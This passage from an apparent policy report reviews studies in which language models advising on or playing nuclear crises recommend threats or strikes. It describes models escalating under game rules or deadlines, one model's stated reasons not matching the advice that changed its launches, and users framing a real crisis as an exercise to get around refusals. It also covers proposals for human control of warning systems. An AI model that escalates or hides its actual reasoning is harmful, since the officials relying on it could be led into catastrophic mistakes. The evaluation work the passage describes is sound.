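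Developers can estimate a warning model's false-alarm rate better than its rate of missed attacks, because they have plenty of data on harmless events but lack data on attacks. The false-alarm rate matters more for avoiding a mistaken launch, but little of the data comes from crises, when false alarms would be most dangerous. A good test record would mean much less for a model that estimates intent, because it has no real cases of preparation for nuclear attack to learn from.

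Testing the software alone would also miss how the display affects the crew. Developers could show two groups of officers the same mix of real launches and false alarms, with an explanation on the screen for only one group. They should keep the explanation only if officers who see it reject more false alarms without rejecting more real launches.

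## Crisis simulations with language models as advisers

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could advise a president on how to respond or draft the list of options. In the largest test so far, eight models advising nuclear-armed states recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use in under 2%. But one of them, GPT-5.2, recommended a nuclear strike almost every time in a different simulation, whose rules guaranteed victory to the side that launched. No published study appears to have measured how much a model's advice changes an experienced official's decision.

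### Leading, advising and drafting

A language model in a crisis simulation can play a national leader, whose choices take effect in the game. It can instead advise a leader, or draft options without recommending one. Only the last two roles are decision support, but people often treat results about AI leaders as evidence about AI advisers. For example, the newsletter Import AI (2026) discussed a study of models playing leaders as a preview of a world in which countries take advice from AI.

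A language model that acts aggressively when playing a leader may not be equally aggressive as an adviser, because a leader has to commit to one move, while an adviser can describe the risks of several. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model in both roles in the same crisis.

### Models that recommend an action

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was the largest test, run by a team from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. The team wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked each model what a particular nuclear-armed state should do. The options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The team asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time. They collected about 380,000 answers, including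 those to further questions on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

The Chinese model GLM chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often, in 23% of its crisis answers. ERNIE, also Chinese, did so least often, in 8%. Gemini chose nuclear use itself most often, at 1.9%, and Claude never chose it.

The models often changed their advice when asked the same question again. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, and five staff officers each ask it once, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will receive a nuclear recommendation. That officer might take it to the briefing without knowing that the model usually advises something else. Software could reduce this problem by running the question many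 times and showing how often each answer came up.

The advice also depended on the country. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Some countries do threaten early nuclear use, so this difference isn't necessarily bias. An earlier benchmark of general foreign policy questions had found models most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain, so a model's record on conventional crises may be a poor predictor of its nuclear advice.

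Wording had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of nuclear options rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. The team did not test deadlines separately or collect answers from human experts, who might recommend nuclear threats just as often.

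*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found far more launches in a simpler game. Nine models each advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha could choose any level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch that destroyed its opponent and won the game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. When Alpha was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

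### Models that play leaders

In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, but his count is too broad to support that figure. It includes every action at or above "limited nuclear use" on his scale, and two of those higher actions only threaten or prepare an attack. A model that went straight to threatening cities would count as having used a nuclear weapon. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's summary of the study, applies the 95% to nuclear threats instead. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times,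 and in two of those cases the simulation had randomly turned a lower choice into a full attack to represent an accident.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat against cities earned its full value only after one side had crossed the nuclear-use threshold. The prompt for one scenario included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action". No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which is worrying, but the rules also made a side that conceded likely to lose.

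Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear-use threshold in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. However, Payne used different crises for the games with and without deadlines, and in some of the deadline games he told the model that its country or government would be destroyed if it lost. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. A better test would run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

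Later simulations produced more restraint. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson let models set their own goals and write their own moves in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version too few times to show whether that instruction or some other feature of the game caused the change. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemates were common.

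The results for GPT-5.2 show how much the setup matters.

| Task given to GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Advise a real country in a multiple-choice crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Advise a side that faces no retaliation in a board game | Nuclear launch in 93% to 100% of runs |
| Lead a country without a deadline | Crossed the nuclear-use threshold in 1 of 6 games |
| Lead a country facing a deadline | Crossed the threshold in 8 of 8 games |

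The last two rows are not directly comparable with the first two, because a game with many turns offers more chances to escalate than a single question. The first two rows both describe single decisions by an adviser, yet their figures differ by more than 90 percentage points.

### Whether models are only playing a game

A model that recommends a launch in a game might advise against one in a real crisis. Touchent called the task a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. Touchent also told the models that their leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians. The high launch rates are therefore weak evidence of what the same models would advise if they believed that people would die.

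Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. They think models escalate partly because they learned from books and official statements that dwell on threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. League and Dawson instead suspect that the goals set by the game cause the escalation. Both explanations could be right, since a model trained on such texts might draw on them mainly when told to win.

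A buyer of a decision-support system needs to know how the model itself behaves, so Panda and Reddie's main objection matters less here. Game-like instructions could also occur in real use. A staff officer might ask for the best way to win a dispute before Friday, or describe a real crisis as an exercise because the model had refused to discuss it. A model that is cautious only when it detects real danger would be unsafe for that officer to use.

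### How much the prompt decides

Small changes to a prompt can make a model much less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think about ways of de-escalating cut the average escalation score by 57%. The number of nuclear actions fell from about six in ten simulations to none. Making the model's output less random cut the score by up to 48%.

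Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on language models in national security. Their results show that a model's tendency to escalate can be changed. But they did not measure whether the calmer model still achieved its country's goals, and a user could just as easily add words that made it more aggressive.

Some instructions that seem unrelated to the substance of the advice can strongly affect it. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs when it was already winning. It launched in 93% when told to write all its analysis in English, and in 37% when told to analyze the same English prompt in Japanese. An official who asked only for a fuller explanation could therefore receive different advice. This sensitivity makes any single launch rate unreliable, but it is also a reason to worry about using the models, because different officers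 would describe the same crisis in different words.

### No known use for nuclear advice

No government is known to use a language model for nuclear advice. General Cotton said in 2024 that Strategic Command was developing AI decision-support tools, but did not say that they contained language models. The simulations also test general-purpose models, and Jensen and colleagues warn that a finished product with its own instructions, documents and tools might behave differently. Critics are right that none of these launch rates can be used to estimate what a language model would do as a real nuclear adviser.

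Testing models before governments adopt them still makes sense. Elbaum and Panter report that US national security agencies have begun using language models, and that developers are working on tools to help senior officials plan courses of action. In the Chinese ship case, a chatbot nearly caused a military boarding even though no one had chosen it as an adviser on China. A general-purpose model could affect a nuclear crisis in the same way, through a report an analyst wrote with its help.

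Tests also go out of date quickly. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, November 2026) informally tested newer models on whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States, but never struck the United States when the countries' names were swapped. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so a government would have to test the exact version it planned to use.

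### Models that draft the options

Much less evidence exists on using models to draft options, although developers already build software for it. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, which turns a commander's mission description into courses of action within seconds. No model in the simulations above was asked to write a list of nuclear options for a leader.

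Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions and let models reject the listed options and propose something else. The models proposed an alternative in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all topics they made 40 proposals, mostly combining listed options or adding conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one proposal included a nuclear element. This is mildly reassuring, but each answer contained only one proposal, so the test did not show how models would put together a list of options for a leader. Such a list can influence the leader's choice through what it omits or puts first.

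In a better test, researchers would have a model draft the full list of options many times for the same crisis and count how often the list included waiting for more data, calling the rival government or making a concession. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, names "failure of strategic imagination" among the dangers of using language models in open-ended wargames. Matlin argues that such games should for now be used to expose the weaknesses of models that might influence decisions, and should not inform policy without safety evidence that outsiders can audit.

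### The 2024 studies and what has changed

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was one of two studies that year that started much of this debate. It had five models play eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions, and ran each simulation ten times. All the models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

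*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with more than 100 national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. On the others, the models could be more aggressive, and the difference depended partly on whether the researchers had the models simulate a discussion among the players or only state the team's decision.

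Those models are now obsolete, and researchers have since tested newer ones in simulations as advisers to real countries, with explicit nuclear options and many more repetitions. The tasks changed along with the models, so the low rate of nuclear use in the largest study does not prove that models have become more cautious. The newer nuclear studies also lack the comparison with experts that made the 2024 wargame useful.

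### What an informative study would measure

The closest existing experiment is the undergraduate thesis on a simulated crisis with North Korea, but the student wrote the AI advice, so the thesis did not test a real model's recommendations. Tao reports in *AI-nuclear integration* that when GPT-3.5 took the same test and followed the wrong advice, it justified five of its nine launches without mentioning that advice. A study of real AI advisers should therefore check whether a model's stated reasons match what changed its answer.

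Such a study could give experienced officials a crisis briefing and record what they would do and how likely they thought an attack was. One group would then see a model's recommendation, a second would see a menu of options drafted by the model, and a third would see the first group's recommendation attributed to a human officer. A fourth group would only get more time to think. All the officials would then decide again. Comparing how each group's answers changed would measure the model's influence, and the human-officer group would show how much of that influence came from the advice itself. Some of the advice would have to be wrong to test whether it leads officials into mistakes.

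In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. Researchers could test this by recording how much of the original evidence officials read after receiving the model's advice, and whether they asked for more.

Finding enough officials would be difficult, because researchers would need about 160 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in launches from 9% to 20%. They could use fewer by measuring how much each person's estimate of the likelihood of an attack changed, which can reveal smaller effects than a yes-or-no decision to launch. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes wargames on AI and nuclear crises whose players had at least ten years of national security experience, so researchers can recruit some suitable people.

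## Proposals to extend human control to warning and advice

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, although each has promised some form of human control over its own weapons. Researchers and campaigners have proposed more specific rules for warning and advice. The most promising would require steps a government can take and demonstrate, such as keeping one sensor feed free of machine learning and testing crews on false alarms. A rival would still find most of these steps hard to verify.

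### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico proposed UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), after consultations that began in July 2025. Biden and Xi had promised human control only over the decision to launch, whereas the Assembly's demand covers the systems that lead up to it. Member states were concerned that AI could distort the information behind a decision and shorten the time to respond. They also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out. The resolution is not legally binding.

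A government could comply with the resolution without changing much. The text does not mention early warning by name. American officials count warning as part of NC3, but a state that runs its satellites separately from its launch orders could exclude the satellites from NC3. The Assembly also left "control" and "oversight" undefined. An officer who watches a fusion tool and approves its output is arguably overseeing it, even with no way to check that output. The most specific condition, that AI must not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, covers the launch decision but not the assessment behind it.

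Switzerland voted in favor but made a similar criticism. Its delegate said that the text ignored what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons and was too vague about follow-up, according to an automatic transcript of the Assembly's disarmament committee (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for it

Israel and North Korea also voted against the resolution, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

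Russia gave the fullest public explanation. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the initiative "clearly premature" because states do not agree on what AI or human control means. Russia also wanted to discuss AI alongside other questions of nuclear stability, mainly among the states that have nuclear weapons.

The United States, Britain and France said in a joint explanation of their votes that they could not support a text that did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3, according to a January 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The only benefits the text mentions do concern nuclear disarmament. Japan abstained partly for the same reason, and Australia voted in favor but wanted the text to say more about the opportunities. However, the text does not forbid any of the uses of AI in warning, so a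 government that wanted those benefits could have voted yes and used AI under human control.

The forum may have mattered more to the nuclear powers than the wording. RSIS suggests that they wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States warned of "a global governance regime" when it opposed a broader resolution on military AI. This supports RSIS's interpretation only indirectly, because the remark was not about nuclear command.

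According to RSIS, China's reasoning resembled that of the Western powers. Pakistan thought the text was too narrow because it left out risks from AI beyond NC3. It also said the text did not account for differences in how states manage their systems and what they disclose about them.

Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico, seeking agreement, had given up much of the draft's ambition and that the nuclear powers had "still elected to turn their back". Softer wording alone may therefore not win the nuclear powers' votes.

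### After the vote

Governments discussed military AI again in Geneva in June 2026, mostly in connection with conventional weapons. The United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia adamantly opposed anything binding, and the participants agreed on little beyond continuing the discussions.

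The Assembly put nuclear command and AI on the agenda for its autumn 2026 session. It is unclear whether states have voted on a successor to resolution 80/23.

On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went slightly further than the Assembly by ending the treaty's first review conference with a warning about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems", according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. That wording fills the gap on early warning in resolution 80/23. Another 46 countries attended as observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, so the declaration does not bind any state that has a warning system to change. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, had already named the divide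 between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the main limits on the UN effort.

### Proposals that go further

A moratorium would be the simplest rule. Nuclear-armed states would agree not to use machine learning for perhaps ten years in a list of critical functions, such as classifying launches or recommending responses. The moratorium would give them time to develop tests, and it wouldn't depend on officers catching the software's mistakes.

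The main difficulty with a moratorium is deciding what to freeze. Admiral Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" of analyzing large streams of data (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). He did not say whether that includes missile warning. If it does, a moratorium would require Strategic Command to remove working software, which is much harder to negotiate than a delay. A freeze on new uses would be easier to accept but would favor whichever country had already adopted the most AI.

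Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes two narrower bans. The first would prohibit any physical connection between algorithms that help with early warning and launch authority. The second would prohibit AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or revising them during a war. The first resembles the firebreak that Klare and Liang proposed, and under either one a person could still pass a false assessment from the warning system to whoever holds launch authority. The targeting ban would do more to protect the president's choice of options. But planners could say that their software only estimates the consequences of striking each target and that a person makes the selection. The ban would achieve very little if that person took the first 50 targets from the software's ranking of 500.

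Kimball also proposes that nuclear-armed states regularly report their AI tools and precautions to a standing group of government experts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also proposes independent audits. Audits would matter even if every government were honest, because the Pentagon's AI projects do not always follow its own guidelines.

Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan argued in War on the Rocks in 2024 that preventing AI from seizing control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch. They wanted governments to go beyond keeping a human in the loop and to learn from the regulation of nuclear power plants, where regulators can set a limit on risk and let the operator decide how to meet it. A risk limit would cover every step leading up to a launch decision, including steps nobody has thought to list, but it would require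 a credible estimate of the risk.

Two other approaches would require less of governments. In 2025, SIPRI researchers argued for shared definitions, which would impose no duty but would let states write one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, promotes fail-safe reviews, in which each nuclear-armed state examines its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorized use and repairs the weak ones. A state can do this without waiting for its rivals. The US Congress ordered such a review in the defense act for fiscal 2022. NTI's *Assessing and managing the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* also sorts uses of AI by risk and advises against automated retaliation, a limit that applies to launching rather than warning.

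| Proposal | Upstream steps covered | Duty | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 80/23 | NC3 as a whole, without naming early warning | Keep human control and publish a policy | The published policy |
| Moratorium | Those on an agreed list | Keep machine learning out | Inspection of software |
| Kimball's bans | Warning and targeting | Separate warning from launch, keep AI out of target selection | Reports to an expert group |
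| Saltini and Pan | All of them | Keep the risk of accidental launch low | A risk estimate |
| SIPRI's definitions | Those the definitions mention | None until states add one | None needed |
| Fail-safe reviews | Those the reviewers examine | Find and repair weaknesses | A public summary |

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards". These safeguards would have to specify procedures, such as what a warning crew does four minutes into an alert.

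### An alarm channel without AI

One safeguard is to keep machine learning out of one complete path from a sensor to the crew. Conventional software would keep applying fixed thresholds to the raw data, and the crew would see its result next to the AI's assessment. This would protect against a single model making the same mistake when it interprets data from two sensors.

Requiring both the AI and the conventional software to raise an alarm before crews could call an attack confirmed would also mean confirming fewer real attacks. Suppose the AI detects 99% of small, faint attacks and the conventional software detects 90%, and their misses are unrelated. Crews could then confirm about 89% of such attacks, and in about 11% of cases only one of the two would raise an alarm. The reduction would be smaller for large attacks, because conventional software already detects them well.

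A rule therefore has to specify what happens when the channels disagree. Capping the crew's report at medium confidence would change what the president is told, but the president would still be notified, because medium confidence is enough for that in Blair's timetable.

The crew would also have to interpret the conventional channel without being influenced by the AI's output. An officer who has just read "97%" on the AI screen may see an attack in ambiguous data on the conventional one. Having one officer work only from the conventional channel would avoid this, but would require another trained person on every shift.

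### Limits on error rates

An absolute limit on mistaken launches would be almost impossible to enforce. If states agreed on a ceiling of 0.1% a year, nobody could tell whether they were meeting it, because Barrett and colleagues' estimate runs from 0.02% to 7%. Better modeling would only partly solve this. Jack Shanahan, the retired general whose Pentagon project led to Maven, wrote in the Arms Control Association's journal in 2025 that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis. He considered exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, and thought there might be no better case for the precautionary principle.

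Governments could instead enforce a rule that, before entering service, a new tool must raise fewer false alarms than the existing software on the same recordings without missing more launches. Low-level alarms are common enough for this test. If the old software raised 150 of them in a year of recordings and the new tool raised 75, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But serious alarms are so rare that even a decade of recordings might not show a difference.

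The limit should cover missed launches as well as false alarms, because a developer can reduce false alarms just by raising the detection threshold. It should also apply to the crew and the software together, in case officers stop questioning a better tool.

### Recorded dissent

A third duty would be to record what each officer thought before seeing the AI's score, and to send any disagreement up the chain of command along with the score.

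Auditors could also use the record to check whether human review was catching the tool's errors. Suppose that over several years a tool issues 1,000 alerts, 50 of them false, and officers disagree with 60. If 40 of those 60 were false, the officers caught 80% of the false alerts and doubted only 20 correct ones. If only three were false, the officers did no better than they would have by picking 60 alerts at random. The number of disagreements is the same in both cases, so auditors would also need to know which alerts were false.

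Officers might also start disagreeing for show if they knew auditors counted their objections. Commanders could reduce that temptation by judging officers on how often their doubts proved right over many alerts and by never punishing a single mistaken doubt. Commanders would also have to protect officers who agreed with a false alarm, since otherwise officers would be safest objecting to everything.

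### Drills with false alarms

Experiments suggest that practice with a machine's failures helps more than general lessons about AI. A rule could require every warning officer to face a mix of convincing false alarms and realistic attacks in a simulator several times a year, and require the government to report how many of each the officers judged correctly.

A government that wanted a good score could make the false alarms easy to spot. To prevent this, outsiders with security clearances could write some of the scenarios, using past incidents and failures that engineers found in the current software. The scenarios would have to change every year, because officers talk to one another and would soon recognize repeated ones.

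The simulator also needs to be physically separate from the live network, or a drill could cause another false alarm like NORAD's in 1979.

### Drafting a rule for sensor fusion

A negotiator who wanted to apply the existing pledges to sensor fusion might begin with one sentence:

> A human shall remain in the loop whenever AI combines sensor data to warn of a nuclear attack.

It has at least six loopholes.

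| How a state could avoid the rule | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| An officer presses "accept" without being able to check anything | Require a comparison with separate evidence |
| Engineers call the software "automation" | Define it by how it works, or cover all software |
| The military bought the tool for regional missile defense | Cover any output that reaches nuclear decision-makers |
| One model judges each sensor separately and combines nothing | Cover single-sensor assessments too |
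| The AI discards a real launch, so there is no warning to approve | Keep conventional software running on all the data |
| A commander suspends the rule in a crisis | Forbid waivers |

The last of these is a realistic concern because the 2011 instruction on missile warning already let site commanders relax a safeguard in a crisis.

With these repairs, the rule is longer but much harder to avoid:

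A rule on warning and advice could cover any software output that reaches a national leader, or the officers who brief that leader, as evidence of a missile attack. Before officers at any command post called an attack confirmed, they would have to compare the assessment with data from a second type of sensor that no machine-learning system had filtered, scored or labeled. Their report would have to give each sensor's result separately, name any machine-learning system involved and include any officer's disagreement. Officers could report lower confidence than the software without a superior's permission. Conventional software would have to examine all the raw data, and its alarms would have to reach the crew even if another system had dismissed them. No commander could waive the rule.

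Two past false alarms provide a rough test of the rule. It would have exposed the error of November 1979, because it requires the kind of comparison that officers made then. In June 1980 the error arose in messages to other command posts, so a comparison made only at NORAD would not have revealed it. The second paragraph therefore applies at any command post.

The rule would not have helped in 1995, because no rule about sensors could have supplied Norway's missing launch notice.

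Until the radars had a track, crews could report an attack only as unconfirmed, yet the president could still order a launch. Negotiators could forbid officers to call the president until the radars confirmed the attack, but in Blair's timetable that would leave only two to seven minutes to find the president and the advisers and make a decision. A government that wants the option of launching under attack is unlikely to accept this. A more realistic addition would require the briefing to begin with what the sensors have not yet confirmed. Preventing a launch on unconfirmed data would require a different kind of rule, one that limits the president.

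Two gaps would remain even if every officer followed the rule. A forecast that an enemy will attack next week is not evidence of missiles in the air, so the rule would not cover a modern version of RYAN. And if a contractor added machine learning to a radar's signal processing in a routine update, the "second type of sensor" would no longer be free of AI, and the crew might not know. To prevent this, the government would have to keep a complete list of the software in every warning sensor and check each update against it.

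### Secrecy and verification

Military planners could object that publishing details of warning software would help an enemy defeat it. This is a good reason to keep detection thresholds and known weaknesses secret, since an adversary who knew what the software ignores could try to make an attack look like that. It is a weaker reason to hide whether an AI-free channel exists or how often crews practice. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Congress published the cause of the fault, the number of missiles shown on each screen and how officers caught the error, which is far more than most of these proposals would require. Drill results are more sensitive, because a low score might tempt an enemy to try deception. Governments could give those results to cleared legislators or auditors and publish only whether the crews met the standard.

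Verification between rivals is much harder. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and Kimball notes that countries could check a freeze on launchers remotely, but satellites cannot show what warning software a state is running. A state could show inspectors one version of that software and later install another. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program and compare it later with the one in use, but they would need access to some of the country's most secret computers, and they could not rule out a second system elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may have no way to verify one another's human control.

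The reply is that upstream limits can be worth adopting without verification. Giving up missiles while a rival cheats may leave a country weaker, but training officers to catch false alarms makes it less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever its rival does. This argument is convincing for drills, recorded dissent and an AI-free channel. It is weaker for a moratorium, because a government that gave up faster or more sensitive warning might fear that its rival had not.

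Voluntary demonstrations could still reduce suspicion. Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers monitored missile-warning data together at a base in Colorado, in case the millennium bug caused false alarms. Governments could similarly let foreign officers watch a simulator drill involving AI. The visitors could not be sure that real crews worked the same way, but they would see that the other side had a procedure for rejecting the machine's assessment. That might ease the fear, raised by American experts, that a rival has connected its warning system directly to its missiles.

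### Definitions and lost benefits

Russia's objection about definitions is strongest against a moratorium, since a ban on AI needs a boundary between AI and other software. Even American experts disagree about whether their own warning system counts as AI. Most of the duties in the longer rule do not need that boundary. Officers can compare two types of sensor, record their doubts and practice with false alarms whether the software was trained on data or programmed by an engineer. Only the AI-free channel requires a definition of AI, which can be narrow, such as software whose decision rules come from training on data.

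Some nuclear-armed states could use the terms before all nine agree on them. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take. An agreement between two governments could include its own definitions, as arms control treaties usually do.

The strength of the Western powers' objection about benefits depends on which rule is under discussion. A moratorium could do harm. If a new tool would halve serious false alarms, from one a year to one every two years, and crews stayed as skeptical as before, a ten-year moratorium would mean about five more serious false alarms. It could also deny leaders the extra time that faster processing might give them. But if the tool made the same mistakes across different sensors, or made crews less critical, the same moratorium would prevent a great deal of danger. Nobody has the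 data to say which is more likely, though a government could collect much of it by running the tool alongside the old system without showing its output to the crew.

The other rules would preserve most of the benefits. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees opportunities for AI in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance. A rule about evidence of an attack would not affect maintenance. Planning is a harder case because it shapes the president's options, and Kimball's targeting ban would deny Strategic Command some of the speed it wants. In early warning, the main drawbacks would be an extra channel to maintain, more staff and some delay before a report counted as confirmed.

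### The risk to the launch pledge

A last objection is that negotiators might damage the one promise they already have. Ford (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that human control over the decision to launch is easy to understand and answers the question most people think of first. China accepted it, but if the United States now insisted on rules for satellites, radars and briefings, China might conclude that the promise was only a way to start asking about its secrets.

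A broader American initiative gives this objection some support. In 2023 the State Department drafted a declaration on the responsible military use of AI that called for human control of actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. Kimball notes that the published version no longer contains that language. A nuclear promise can therefore drop out when it is part of a larger package. Similarly, France and Britain voted against Resolution 80/23 even though it quoted their own commitment.

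Negotiators could avoid much of this risk by leaving the launch pledge as it is and putting the duties for warning and advice in a separate agreement. If talks on that agreement failed, the pledge would still stand. States could also start with measures they adopt on their own, such as drills and fail-safe reviews, and compare results later.

Limiting a pledge to the launch decision also carries a risk. A leader who has promised human control may feel no need to ask how the warning software works, and the public may assume that the promise covers that software. A government could correct that impression without negotiation by publicly stating which steps before the launch decision its pledge covers.
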